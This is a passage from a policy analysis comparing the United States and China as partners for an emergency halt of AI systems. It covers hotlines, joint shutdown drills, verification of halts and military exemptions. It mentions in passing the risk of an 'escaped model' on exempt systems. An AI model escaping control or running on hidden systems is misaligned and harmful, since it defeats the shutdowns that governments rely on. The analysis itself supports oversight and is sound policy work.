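| Visibility | Low for single models, higher for large network cuts | High for public services, low for internal and military systems |
| Durability | Few domestic checks; depends heavily on Xi | Courts, Congress and elections can all reverse it |

The tests on ability leave out Chinese tenants' computing abroad, which Beijing can order them to stop but cannot cut off itself.

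Xi has been more willing than Trump to publicly support limits on AI. At the White House in September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But China has an interest in slowing the United States, which is ahead, so American officials may discount what Xi says. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing also wants the dialogue to help its own industry.

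American officials often describe losing the race as the greater danger. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If he meant this literally, *g* is very large for the United States, and Beijing should not expect a long pause. His warning is weaker evidence of how the United States would respond to an escaped model, which an American government would want to stop in its own interest.

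Outsiders can see much of what happens to American AI services. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June, customers posted notices the same night, and Chinese officials could have read them. Those officials could not have checked whether Anthropic's staff were still using the model internally. Foreign users would also notice if a Chinese chatbot stopped working, but Chinese journalists could not freely report that a copy was still running somewhere. Outside researchers can sometimes see large network cuts within minutes, because the affected networks disappear from the routing tables that direct internet traffic. A large network cut is China's bluntest measure, and it may also be the easiest to verify, though it leaves the computers running.

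Both countries have a poor record of keeping their commitments. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after the Obama administration negotiated it, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Xi promised in 2015 that China would not support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security companies saw fewer intrusions for a time, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

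### The case for China as the more credible partner

China's advantage is that few people could stop Xi from keeping his word. No independent court could suspend his order, no opposition party could campaign against it, and he faces no election. Companies would probably follow a clear order from him. An American president who promised a three-month halt might face a lawsuit from a cloud company in the first week.

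Beijing has also kept some costly promises. Bessent said in September that China was on track to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had agreed to, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). It was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. Both sides can easily count soybean shipments, so China's compliance may reflect how visible the promise was more than how reliable China is.

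But few people can stop Xi from either keeping a promise or breaking it. China has also closed channels to show displeasure. It canceled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing might not answer an AI alert at such a moment, when the channel would be most valuable.

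### The case for the United States as the more credible partner

Cheating would be hard to hide in the United States. A secret exception for one large cloud company would involve thousands of employees and customers, and its competitors would have reason to complain. Listed companies would have to tell investors about a long halt. Members of Congress could hold hearings, as they did after Commerce's order to Anthropic. Beijing would not have to rely on the president's word if it could learn from public reports what American companies were doing.

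Washington has also shown that it will take a leading American model offline, which Beijing has not done with a Chinese one. The Chinese side might reply that the order was mainly meant to keep foreigners away from the model and had nothing to do with helping China. Washington also reversed the order within three weeks. The order is therefore better evidence of what Washington can do than of what it would do at Beijing's request.

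The United States looks like the more credible partner for a halt of a few days, which would end before most lawsuits or elections could interfere. China's greater ability to sustain a halt would matter more in a pause of several months. But a longer pause also leaves more time to cheat, and China would have to let outsiders see much more than it does now. Neither country could credibly promise to stop all its large AI computing for months, but both could credibly promise to pass on a warning and to stop a named model on their own territory, because they would usually want to do so anyway.

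### What would raise credibility

The easiest improvement would be for each country to name the people who answer the channel at any hour, along with deputies who can reach the regulators and companies that would carry out a halt. They would need a way to prove who they are. Operators in Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour. If the United States and China did the same, each would quickly notice when the other had stopped answering.

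Joint drills could start small. Schelling suggested that two parties who don't trust each other can break a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither risks much at a time. The two governments might first practice sending and confirming a fictional alert. Later, each could shut down a harmless model in an agreed data center while the other checked that it had stopped.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 25 percent chance that China is a reliable partner. A reliable partner would pass a drill 95 percent of the time and an unreliable one 40 percent of the time. If China passes, Washington should raise its estimate to

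(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.40) ≈ 44 percent,

which is above the one-in-three threshold. If both kinds of partner would pass equally often, the drill would tell Washington nothing. A useful drill therefore has to be hard for an insincere government, for example because it takes place at short notice and interrupts paying customers.

Governments could also make halts easier to observe. Each could keep accounts on the other's main AI services and send them a question every few minutes to see quickly whether a public service had stopped. For a whole data center, they could exchange electricity readings or let a few resident inspectors watch the machines. Governments would still struggle to prove that a single rented cloud account had been suspended. The cloud company might show the other government its logs, but it would have to hide other customers' data, and a hostile government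 could forge the logs.

Any agreement would also have to exempt military systems, because neither country would switch off computers its armed forces depend on during a crisis. It would be better to declare these exemptions in advance. If China said that 5 percent of the computing at a group of sites was military, American observers would expect activity there to fall by 95 percent. Without the declaration, they might take the remaining 5 percent as proof of cheating, and the United States might restart its own machines.

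Declared exceptions reveal to the rival roughly how much military computing a country has. A government could also label a commercial project as military to keep it running, and an escaped model could be on an exempt system. The two sides could limit the size of the exceptions and require each military to search its own machines, though each would have to take the other's results largely on trust. The Shenzhen understanding would not help with this, because it concerns who makes military decisions and does not require either military to stop a computer.

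Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on who answers the channel and which incidents to report, without settling the harder questions about halts.
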